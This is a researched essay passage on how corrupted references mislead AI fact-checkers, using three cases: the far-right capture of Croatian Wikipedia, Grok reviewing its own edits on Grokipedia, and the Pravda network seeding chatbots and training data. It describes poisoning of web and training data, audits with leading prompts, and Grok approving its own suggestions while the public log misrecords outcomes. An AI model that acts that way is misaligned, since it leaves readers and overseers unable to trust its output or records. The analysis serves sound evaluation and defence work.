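Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own articles, rules and administrators, and largely governs itself. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and slanted its articles on history and politics towards the views of the Croatian far right. The Wikimedia Foundation, quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, said the group "consisted of real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

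The administrators' main subject was the Second World War, and they played down the crimes of the Ustaše, a Croatian fascist movement. The Ustaše took power in 1941 in a Nazi puppet state called the Independent State of Croatia, and over the next four years they massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents.

### How the group kept control

The edition's founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) draws on interviews with editors who remembered the change. For a time, one of the new leaders was almost the only active "bureaucrat", a user who can grant administrator rights, so anyone who wanted those rights had to be on good terms with that person. The new leaders agreed on their positions in private chats and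 then presented them to other editors as settled.

Administrator rights let the group decide which version of a disputed article survived. In August 2013 an unregistered user added a sentence to the introduction of the article on anti-fascism, linking the word to "neo-communist groupthink", genocide and "genetic, spiritual, moral, and creative disorder". One editor kept removing the sentence and another kept restoring it. *The Curious Case of Croatian Wikipedia* (GregorB, 2019), which uses letters in place of the administrators' names, reports that "Z" protected the page with the sentence still in it, then kept editing the page and corrected a typo in the sentence. When the editor who had been removing the sentence complained on the talk page, "Q" replied, "Workers of the world, unite!"

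An administrator later blocked that editor indefinitely and listed the removal of the sentence among the reasons. When another editor tried to file a formal complaint against two administrators, one of them deleted the complaint and blocked the editor indefinitely. Many others gave up and left, including some administrators who disagreed with the group.

The leading administrator, who used the name Kubura, ran about eighty sockpuppets, fake accounts that one person uses to pose as several people. These accounts joined discussions and voted in elections for administrator. In 2014 only about 150 editors made more than five edits a month, so even a few dozen fake voters could decide an election. Wikipedia relies on checkusers, trusted volunteers who can see the internet addresses behind accounts, to detect sockpuppets. One of Kharazian and colleagues' interviewees said that a leading member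 of the group had installed two friendly checkusers, and that one of them later fabricated data to protect himself.

The administrators also enforced rules selectively. The article on Josip Broz Tito, the communist leader of postwar Yugoslavia, called him a dictator. When an editor changed this to "autocrat" and cited a source, Q blocked him for 30 days for vandalism, arguing that Tito was both and that giving only the milder word misled readers. Editors repeatedly tried to add "fascist" or "war criminal" to the article on Ante Pavelić, who led the Ustaše, but Z and others removed the words. Other interviewees recalled that an editor was blocked for "hate speech" after pointing out the far-right bias, and that LGBT-related text was deleted over small points of style.

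### Jasenovac, Glina and Poland

Jasenovac, run by the Ustaše, was the third largest concentration camp in wartime Europe. The English, German, French and Spanish editions of Wikipedia called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp".

Historians and museums estimate that 80,000 to 100,000 people were killed there. At one point the Croatian article gave 1,654, about 2% of the lower estimate. That number came from Roman Leljak, a self-styled researcher with no academic background. OBCT's *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, an article by a research centre on the Balkans, illustrates his methods with a recipe that a prisoner had written down, which Leljak presented as a recipe for a dish served in the camp. When an editor objected to the figure, Z blocked him for 30 days and called all other sources "fabrications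 and lies".

Other distortions were deletions. When an editor added a sourced mention of the wartime massacres in Glina to the town's article, Q removed it and protected the page, citing "frequent vandalism".

The edition also claimed that Hitler had invaded Poland because Poles were committing genocide against Germans. A newspaper columnist attacked the claim on 27 March 2018, and the news site Balkan Insight reported its removal two days later. The sentence about anti-fascism had also disappeared in 2013, soon after a newspaper printed it. Press coverage could get a sentence removed, but the same administrators remained in charge of the article.

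### Why correction took about a decade

Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia* that editors had complained about the Croatian edition since about 2007 and newspapers since 2010. In September 2013 the scandal reached the front page of the daily Jutarnji list, and Croatia's education minister told students to use the English edition or another large one instead. Jimmy Wales said he was interested in the allegations. Five years later, after another round of press reports, the Wikimedia Foundation still had no comment.

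On English Wikipedia, someone who loses an argument can appeal to editors who took no part in it. On Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators had driven such editors out, and there was no written procedure for removing an administrator. That left Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers from all editions coordinate. Editors opened several requests for comment there, but for years these produced no solution.

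The Foundation's staff rarely intervene in how an edition governs itself. They left the dispute over the Anti-Defamation League to editors who argued in public, but on the Croatian edition they left decisions to the administrators who were the subject of the complaints.

In November 2020 volunteers on Meta-Wiki banned Kubura from all Wikimedia projects for using fake accounts. The Record's headline credits the Foundation with the ban, but Smallbones attributes it to the volunteers' request for comment. Outsiders may have found sockpuppets easier to judge than disputes over history, since account data can show that two users are one person and can be understood without reading Croatian. One participant, though he had joined the case partly because of the whitewashing, said that Kubura had an "army of socks". Several other administrators lost their rights in March 2021.

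### The 2021 assessment

The Foundation hired an outside expert, who began work in February 2021, three months after the ban. The expert, a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian with long experience of analysing organized disinformation, remained anonymous, presumably for safety. The resulting report, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021), is 61 pages long, and about a third of it consists of case studies.

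The expert concluded that the group had deliberately distorted the edition, and that the way the edition was created was partly to blame. Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, but since 2003 each language has had its own Wikipedia alongside the older Serbo-Croatian one. The split let editors sort themselves by political outlook, so each edition lost people who would have objected. The expert recommended that the Croatian community rebuild its self-governance with outside help, that the editions choose administrators jointly, and that they explore merging again.

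The Foundation had an interest in the outcome because it commissioned the assessment, but the expert still criticized the Foundation. The report treats the failure of the complaint system as a serious weakness in how Wikipedia's volunteers and the Foundation govern the projects. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

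Case studies show how a distortion worked but not how common it was. The expert found "profound distortion of content in hundreds of articles", according to Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?*. But for Kubelka and Šoštarić's *Wikipedia opposite the Croatian Encyclopaedia*, 24 experts compared a random sample of 250 Croatian Wikipedia articles from the start of the captured period with their counterparts in the national encyclopedia. They rated 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral and only 2% clearly not neutral, and found 74% free of errors.

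Both results can be right. If 500 of the edition's roughly 213,000 articles were distorted, a random sample of 250 would miss all of them 56% of the time. The people who captured the encyclopedia had no reason to falsify articles about chemistry or football, so an accuracy audit can give a captured encyclopedia a respectable score.

### Why the Croatian edition and not the Serbian one

Having separate editions can't fully explain the takeover, since the Serbian edition dates from the same split and nobody took it over in the same way. To find out why the two differed, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022. Five worked mainly on the Croatian edition, four on the Serbian, one on the English, and five across editions.

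| | Croatian edition | Serbian edition |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reading it each month | 4 million | 4 million |
| Active editors each month | 181 | 318 |
| Early route to administrator rights | personal ties to the leading group | about a month of editing |
| Rules for removing an administrator | none as late as June 2021 | a vote, open only to established accounts |
| Written policy on blocks | still a proposal in October 2022 | detailed policy |

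They proposed that an edition is at risk when three conditions coincide: it is worth capturing, its leaders have been slow to admit newcomers to positions of power, and it runs on personal relationships instead of formal rules and organizations. In this case, a large audience that cared about national history made an edition worth capturing. The Serbian edition had a strong local association, Wikimedia Serbia, whose public work made a takeover harder to hide. Its editors also held opposing political views, "like 50-50" according to one of them, so neither side could easily silence the other.

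The researchers acknowledge that an edition's value as a target can't explain why the Croatian and Serbian editions differed, because both were attractive. It might explain why nobody captured the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, though the interviews need to be read with care here too. One editor said the Serbo-Croatian edition had the fewest readers of the four, but in the researchers' own figures it was read on twice as many devices as the Bosnian edition.

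The effects of openness and formal rules are harder to separate. The Serbian edition had both and the Croatian edition had neither, so comparing them can't show whether either would have been enough alone. The Serbian edition also had three-quarters more active editors, partly because more people speak Serbian, and that could have protected it regardless of its rules.

The missing rules may also be partly a result of the takeover rather than a cause of it. The Croatian rule pages that the researchers examined date from 2021 and 2022, after the capture, and administrators who blocked their critics had little reason to write a policy restricting blocks. Two of the interviewees had edited the Croatian edition since 2004 or 2005 and could describe its early years, but they were recalling events from well over a decade before and already knew the outcome.

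None of the researchers was fluent in the languages concerned. They interviewed in English and used machine translation to read the editions' discussions of governance, which raised the same themes as the interviews. Two former administrators who reportedly played key roles did not reply, and most participants saw capture as a threat. The Signpost, reviewing the study, added that it rests on a single case of capture. However, editors of the Azerbaijani Wikipedia have complained of similar problems, including fake accounts, abusive blocks, decisions made in private chats, and revisionist articles on the Armenian genocide.

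It is also uncertain how healthy the Serbian edition was. The Record reports that the assessment pointed to possible far-right editing there too, and Al Jazeera reports that it found articles across the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian editions that distorted the facts about convicted war criminals. By the end of March 2026 the Foundation had banned a group of Serbian Wikipedia users. Foreign media mostly took them for ultranationalists, but The Signpost (2026) described a mix of government supporters, opponents and people with little interest in politics. The bans make the edition a less certain example of resistance, though they don't show that it was captured.

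Given these objections, the Croatian case supports a narrower claim than a theory of capture. When one group controls appointments, blocks and account checks, and no local rule can remove its members, other editors can't correct the edition from inside.

### Repairs since 2020

By June 2021 editors were rewriting articles, and some who had left were coming back. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues, "You can actually work now on Croatian Wikipedia." He had written about minority languages in Croatia, which he thought would have been impossible under the old administrators. By July 2022 the edition had basic rules on administrators' conduct.

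A newer administrator said fighting vandalism left little time for writing more rules. The number of people making at least five edits a month rose above 200 between 2020 and early 2022 but fell to about 135 by July 2024. The assessment had warned that banned administrators might return under new names, and a small community has fewer people to notice them. The Croatian edition remains separate from the others, despite the recommendation to explore a merger. These signs of better government and limited capacity don't measure accuracy. To measure it, someone would need to recheck the distorted articles one by one, because a random sample would miss most of them.

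### What a checker would have returned in 2015

If a developer ran FActScore's procedure on a 2015 snapshot of Croatian Wikipedia, from the middle of the captured period, the verdicts on most subjects would be about as good as those from any smaller edition. The exact verdicts on wartime history would depend on the articles' wording that year. The best-documented distortions date from 2013 and from 2017 onwards, but they show the kinds of error to expect.

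The checker would mark a falsehood as "supported" if administrators had inserted it, as with the claim that Jasenovac was merely a labour camp. It would wrongly flag a true claim if they had deleted the supporting fact. For example, a model that mentioned the massacres at Glina would lose marks if the checker consulted only the town's article. If an article gave historians' estimates alongside those of deniers, as the Jasenovac article did, the verdict would depend on which passage the checker retrieved.

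Checking the citations would not have revealed the problem. The unregistered user had copied the sentence about anti-fascism word for word, typos included, from the far-right website hkv.hr, which the footnote cited. A program that checked whether the cited page supported the sentence would have found a perfect match. The newspaper Novosti later reported that Q wrote for the same website, which Q denied. According to *The shame of Croatian Wikipedia*, the Serbian tabloid Telegraf's summary of a Croatian report, the first footnote in the Jasenovac article led to a newspaper interview with Igor Vukić, an author who plays down the camp's crimes. The article's links went to real publications, but OBCT found no scientific literature among its references, which came almost entirely from the right-wing press.

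A list of approved sources would have caught this only if someone outside the group had compiled it. Niwa and colleagues admit websites that Wikipedia cites at least twice. Under that rule, the Croatian administrators could have added a website to the list by citing it in two articles.

BAFE would have accepted the inserted falsehoods without reaching its Google search. Comparing language editions would have worked better, because four large editions contradicted the Croatian description of Jasenovac. A program that checked any of them could have flagged the description for a person to examine. The Croatian edition's logs and page histories also showed administrators blocking people for sourced edits and protecting pages against such edits, but FActScore reads only the text of the article.

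## Grokipedia: a machine-maintained encyclopedia that stopped updating

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that a language model, Grok, writes and edits. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, launched it on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too liberal. It opened with 885,279 articles, according to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. By August 2026 the company claimed on the site's landing page to have more than six million, close to English Wikipedia's seven million. The articles had stopped changing by then, but the company had not announced this.

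### How an article changes

In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports that Musk said his programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and add, modify and delete text. Wikipedia's licence allows others to copy its text.

Readers can't edit the articles, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change through a form. Grok decides whether to accept it. A suggestion starts "in review", becomes "approved" or "rejected", and if approved ends as "implemented" (DiResta and Robertson, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, 2026). Each article has a public log of its suggestions and their outcomes.

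Grokipedia has no talk pages where readers can argue with a decision. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, calls the design a walled garden that lacks many of Wikipedia's interactive functions. The Grokipedia article about the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta falsely stated that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta recounts that she flagged the error through the site's form soon after the launch, and that Grok corrected it about two weeks later.

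### Grok reviews its own suggestions

Grok also suggests changes to the articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) describes how the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, analysed edits from the first months. Grok's suggestions rose sharply in December 2025, overtook people's, and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Many seemed to come from trending topics or the day's news on X, Musk's social network. The median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes.

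Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. In one case, it proposed adding to the article on congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the proposal because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement".

Grok rejects some of its own suggestions, but these rates don't measure whether it accepts the right ones. Someone would have to check a sample of accepted suggestions against outside sources to find out. One example gives reason to worry about the result. On 31 January 2026, a day after the US government released a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him, though the new batch mentioned him several times. If the same model proposes and reviews a false statement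 using the same sources, it can easily make the same mistake twice.

It is unclear how much influence Musk has over Grok's decisions. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Columbia Journalism Review that Grokipedia was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". On the Croatian Wikipedia, a group had to win elections and drive out its critics to control the articles. Nobody would need to do that on Grokipedia, because one company already runs the model that writes the articles, judges the complaints and keeps the log.

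The arrangement is especially problematic for a developer who wants to check Grok's own answers against Grokipedia. If Grok gets a fact wrong, Grokipedia may well contain the same error, and the checker will then mark the answer as supported. That would come close to the extreme case in the first section's calculation, in which the checker catches none of the model's errors.

### Copied text and new sources

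In *What did Elon change?* (2025), Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared Grokipedia with a copy of Wikipedia. They found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer but much of their content derived from Wikipedia. Indicator, a publication Mantzarlis co-founded, reports that over half of the entries largely follow Wikipedia. Grok had rewritten a smaller set, often on sensitive topics, and added sources that were less reputable.

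About 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, went to sources that Wikipedia's editors had deprecated or rated generally unreliable, DiResta reports from the same research. The difference was largest on controversial subjects:

| Controversial articles that cite at least one source Wikipedia's editors rate as | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| generally unreliable | 85.3% | 53% |
| blacklisted | nearly 22% | 2.0% |

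Grokipedia also cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, out of roughly 43 million citations.

These comparisons use Wikipedia's own list of source ratings. Musk and Sanger reject that list, so they could reply that the figures show only that Grok departs from Wikipedia editors' judgments, as Musk intended. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) doesn't depend on the ratings because it sorts citations by type of source. The researchers matched 1,000 of the most heavily revised Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, and in September 2026 repeated the comparison with 200 articles on core topics. Both times, Grokipedia drew a smaller share of its citations from academic and news sources and cited fewer sources per 1,000 words. On the core topics, its academic share was lower in 88% of the pairs.

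None of this measures accuracy, since a blog can be right and a journal article wrong. PolitiFact looked at what Grok had added to the copied text and found additions with no references, additions that their citations didn't support, and misleading or opinionated claims. PolitiFact also made a mistake of its own, wrongly correcting one Grokipedia sentence. Sanger reviewed the first version in *Grokipedia* and traced several errors in the article about him to bad sources. He argued that a person would have doubted those sources, particularly where others contradicted them.

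The copying also makes agreement between Wikipedia and Grokipedia weaker evidence that a claim is true. A checker that finds the same date in both may have found one volunteer's sentence twice. When a Wikipedia editor corrects a mistake, it remains in Grokipedia's copy until Grok revises the article.

### More detail, more errors

Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, makes a case for Grokipedia by comparing its article about him with Wikipedia's. The Wikipedia article has 700 words and no errors, but he thinks it dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's article has 5,600 words. He found it repetitive and badly written, but concluded that Grok was good at finding details in remote corners of the internet and could add context and balance that Wikipedia often lacks. DiResta and Robertson also describe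 many Grokipedia articles as thorough and well structured, and think such an encyclopedia could cover more people and events, especially with humans involved.

Wide coverage would help a fact-checker. FActScore wrongly flagged Hibo Wardere's memoir because Wikipedia didn't mention the book, and a longer article might have.

But Adair also counted 32 errors in the article, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". That is one error for every 175 words. Only seven of the 32 were details that Grok seemed to have made up. FActScore's passages hold up to about 190 words, so if the errors were spread evenly, a typical passage from this article would contain one. Few people know enough about a subject to do this kind of count, and one article isn't enough to estimate the error rate across six million, but this one shows how much a checker could wrongly confirm.

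His other article merges him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. According to the article, he played in the minor leagues for 19 years, managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, and then founded PolitiFact. A checker that consulted it would mark the claim that PolitiFact's founder had managed the White Sox as supported.

### The freeze

In the summer of 2026, DiResta or her colleague Ronald Robertson, a research scientist at Stanford, noticed that some suggestions had been "in review" for more than six weeks. The two first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they suggested adding an uncontroversial fact to Grokipedia's SpaceX article, which didn't mention that Musk's rocket company had gone public on 12 June. Other readers had already suggested the same change, some the day after the share sale, and all the requests were still waiting.

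The researchers then checked whether Grok was still reviewing suggested edits to popular pages. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its articles, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles that contain a given word. They entered the 10,000 most common words in article titles and collected more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions. They found none that had been accepted or rejected in the previous three months. On the ChatGPT article, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day they arrived, and had not accepted or rejected any since.

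DiResta and Robertson considered several explanations:

- **Avoidance of sensitive subjects.** The queue had stopped for a second-division football club as well as for the largest political articles, including those about both main American parties.
- **A flood of spam.** Some 97% of suggestions carried the tag for updating information, and before the stop Grok had accepted 76.5% of the factual ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tag doesn't prove that a suggestion is sincere or correct.
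- **A fault in the public queue only.** Grok might have gone on editing out of sight. The researchers compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and the body text of every one was unchanged.

Finding no change in a random sample of 480 pages would still be compatible with Grok having edited up to about 0.6% of all articles. The archived pages were not a random sample, because people tend to archive pages that interest them, but those are also the pages an active maintainer would be most likely to update.

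The halt in updates seems to have begun inside the company's own system. Two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had made 57.8% of all the suggestions in the sample, and they stopped making them in stages between March and mid-April. This share is lower than the Tow Center's figure of three-quarters, perhaps because the sample covers different pages and includes months when only people were sending suggestions.

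By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People had sent an average of 216 a week since April, or only about 3,000 in total. If both figures cover the same pages, most of the backlog must have built up before April, so the queue was probably falling behind before it stopped.

Thirteen contributors had made 42.6% of all the suggestions from people, and the most active had sent more than 8,000. One frequent contributor complained in mid-June that reviews had been stuck for over 50 days. He wrote that a member of the xAI team had acknowledged the problem but couldn't give him an update.

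### A log that changed afterwards

The log of suggestions was also unreliable. When the researchers compared it with records the Tow Center had saved, they found that many suggestions Grok had accepted were now listed as rejected.

The likely cause is a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March. Each suggestion is attached to the passage the reader highlighted. Where the rewrite changed that passage, the software could no longer find it and marked the suggestion as "rejected" with the message "Highlighted section not found". The article on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved suggestions from launch week. Nine now appear as rejected, even though the article seems to include the suggested changes.

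Calculating Grok's acceptance rate from the log now therefore gives too low a figure, and the 76.5% above may also be too low. The error can also hide who is responsible for a sentence. If a reader persuaded Grok to insert a false statement in November, the log may show that Grok refused. A separate feed of site-wide edits had stopped working between 12 January and 5 March.

The Croatian Wikipedia's page histories at least recorded what its administrators had done, but researchers studying Grokipedia had to rely on copies that the Tow Center and the Internet Archive happened to have made.

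### Checking a claim about SpaceX in July

Suppose that in July 2026 a developer ran FActScore's procedure with Grokipedia as the reference, and a model wrote, "SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, went public on 12 June 2026." The program would split this into four atomic claims: Musk founded SpaceX, he did so in 2002, SpaceX has gone public, and it did so on 12 June. It would find support for the first two in the SpaceX article but nothing about the share sale, so it would mark the other two as unsupported and score a completely true answer 2 out of 4.

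A model trained before June might write, "SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, is privately owned." The last of these three claims is false, but an article that hadn't changed since April probably still described SpaceX as private. If so, a fact-checker relying on that article would score the outdated answer 3 out of 3.

Adding BAFE's fallback to Google fixes only half of this.

| Claim in July 2026 | Truth | Grokipedia alone | Grokipedia, then Google |
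|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX went public on 12 June | true | unsupported | supported |
| SpaceX is privately owned | false | supported | supported |

The search would find news of the share sale and confirm the true claim. The search would never run for the false claim, because the old article had already confirmed it. The two answers would then get the same score. If the developer used the scores from Grokipedia alone as a training reward, the model would learn to prefer the outdated answer.

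FActScore's copy of Wikipedia is much older, but its date is known, so users can leave out questions about later events. The developer in this example would have had no reason to do that, since Grokipedia was online, growing until recently, and supposedly maintained around the clock. DiResta and Robertson's first test, which is to look up a recent, well-documented event and see whether the article mentions it, would have exposed the problem in a minute.

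### AI systems that cite Grokipedia

Few developers are likely to choose Grokipedia as their only reference, but a checker that searches the web can still come across it. In March 2026 the search-data company Ahrefs counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, and about 25 million of Wikipedia, or about 70 times as many. DiResta and Robertson, who report the figures, call the smaller number "not trivial". The count predates the freeze, so it doesn't show how often AI systems cited Grokipedia after its articles stopped changing.

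Programs may also read the site far more than people do. Grokipedia's own counter recorded over 83 million views of its article on Barack Obama between October 2025 and August 2026. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits to the entire site in June. At that rate, the whole site would take about a year to receive 83 million visits, but it had existed for only nine months. Either one of these figures is badly wrong, or a large share of the views comes from automated requests.

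Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia as a source, partly because of circular sourcing, but its errors could still reach Wikipedia through other websites that repeat them.

### Updating resumes

In August DiResta and Robertson couldn't tell whether the company was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project. Updating resumed in late September, after a gap of about five months. On 30 September a Russian report by Монахова, *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, said that Grok had already reviewed the articles on Obama and Musk. The next day *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Grokipedia was accepting edits again and had released version 0.3, with a new logo and redesigned home and live-edits pages.

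Most of the announced changes concerned the site's appearance. Grok still writes the articles and judges suggestions about them. In November, more than a month after the restart, Adair still found the articles "often out of date".

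## Search results as the reference: the Pravda network

When a fact-checker uses the open web as its reference, no one maintains all of that reference. Millions of people and companies write the pages, and each can correct only its own. A search engine ranks the pages and the checker reads the top few, so the ranking determines which pages count as evidence. Search companies try to rank useful and trustworthy pages highly, but they don't check each page's facts.

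The quality of this reference varies from claim to claim. A search about a famous film returns pages from many independent publishers, but a search about an invented event in a small Ukrainian village may return only the sites that spread the story. SAFE has this weakness because it relies on Google, and OpenAI's web-browsing graders have it too.

### What the network is

The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. "Pravda" is Russian for "truth", and the network is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 sites in the network, aimed at 49 countries and written in dozens of languages.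 Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and says that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the sites publish about 20,000 articles every two days, or 3.6 million a year. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit and NewsGuard concluded that the network is meant for AI models rather than people. That is plausible, but the sites may also have tried and failed to attract readers, as many propaganda sites do.

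### How its pages reached Wikipedia and chatbots

*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the Atlantic Council's disinformation research group DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922 of the links, the Ukrainian edition 580 and the English edition 133. Many were in biographies or accounts of the war. The count doesn't measure false statements, and some of the Ukrainian pages documented Russian military losses. DFRLab interprets bursts of new links as strategic, but an editor could also have cited one of these sites after mistaking it for a local newspaper.

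A chatbot with web access can find the network's pages while answering a question, and a developer can include them in the text used to train a model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 in English a year later. That is tiny next to the about two billion pages in each monthly release, and developers filter the archive before they use it. But a model that learned a false claim this way could share the error with a grader that searches the web.

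### Two audits, two results

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots that April and found a rate of 5% (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
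| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each put eight times |
| Wording | neutral, leading, or intended to produce misinformation | neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | repeating the claim as fact, or with only a caveat | confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

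The two audits' failure rates differ almost sevenfold, but the shares of answers that link to the network are fairly close. In both audits, most of the false answers had no such link. NewsGuard counted 151 false answers (33.55%), and at least 95 of them didn't link to a Pravda site, though two of its ten chatbots never cite sources. In the later audit, only 4 of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network.

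Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links mainly to data voids, topics on which a search finds few or no credible pages. None of the 96 answers to their three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, cited the network. All 34 citations appeared in answers to five narrow questions. One was whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia, a detail that mainstream news organizations had not covered.

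This only weakly supports their explanation. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 citations, so the pattern may reflect one product's search more than the web. The researchers had also written some of the narrow questions to match Pravda stories, which made a search likely to find those stories. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that the chatbots made up some of the false answers themselves.

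The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's audit, titled a later article *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) and wrote in its subtitle that propaganda exploits gaps in online information. The remaining dispute is over whether the network fills these gaps deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues doubt it, because the sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. The network publishes 10,000 articles a day, so it will fill some gaps even if it doesn't target them.

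### How the choice of questions changes the result

One of NewsGuard's prompts, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", invited chatbots to explain a ban that never happened. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. The later audit asked, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and none of the 32 answers linked to a Pravda site.

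*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), measured how the wording of questions affected the sources chatbots cited. Four chatbots answered questions about the war in five languages. They cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased questions, and 24% for requests for material supporting a pro-Russian view. An audit of the same chatbots would therefore have reported about 18% if it had asked equal numbers of each type, but 11% if it had asked only the neutral questions.

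Wording alone probably can't explain a sevenfold gap. If NewsGuard's neutral prompts had produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two groups of prompts would have needed a rate of 48% to reach its average. In the ISD study, the most hostile wording only doubled the rate, though that study counted citations rather than false answers. NewsGuard's stricter scoring also raised its figure, since an answer that repeated a claim still counted as a failure even if it urged caution. Alyukov and colleagues may have found a lower rate partly because they ran their test about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. Five of their 13 questions came from that report, so the companies had time to fix those answers.

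The low figure is the better guide to what an ordinary user will see, but a fact-checker's queries include the names and numbers in the claim it is checking. For a false claim about 13 laboratories in Armenia, the query will resemble the narrow questions that led Copilot to the network. Such claims are probably a small share of what a fact-checker sees, but it is badly needed for them.

### Findings from 2026

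The largest study so far, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), supports the lower estimate. Its automated system put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often.

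Rates are higher on more obscure claims. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights organization that the EU has sanctioned, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers treated the organization's material as legitimate or endorsed it. Some of the models were old or small, and OpenAI said it had already retired its model in the test.

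The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that assesses news sites, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), each model repeated a false or contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers, counting answers that named the source and warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers (28% of those that repeated it) and Mistral in about a third (48% of those that repeated it).

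One question was whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye. It had not, but Russia's defence ministry had announced that it had. Claude reported the announcement and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. A checker built on a model like that could pass a claim on one run and fail it on the next.

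*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a test conducted with NewsGuard that compared chatbots with search engines, using 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than the search engines, which NPR counted as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

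The chatbots' advantage may come from judging who is behind a page. When asked about a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT said that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. But a fact-checking model instructed only to decide whether the retrieved passages support a claim, as in FActScore, may answer "True" even when it recognizes the passages as propaganda.

### Removing bad pages or writing good ones

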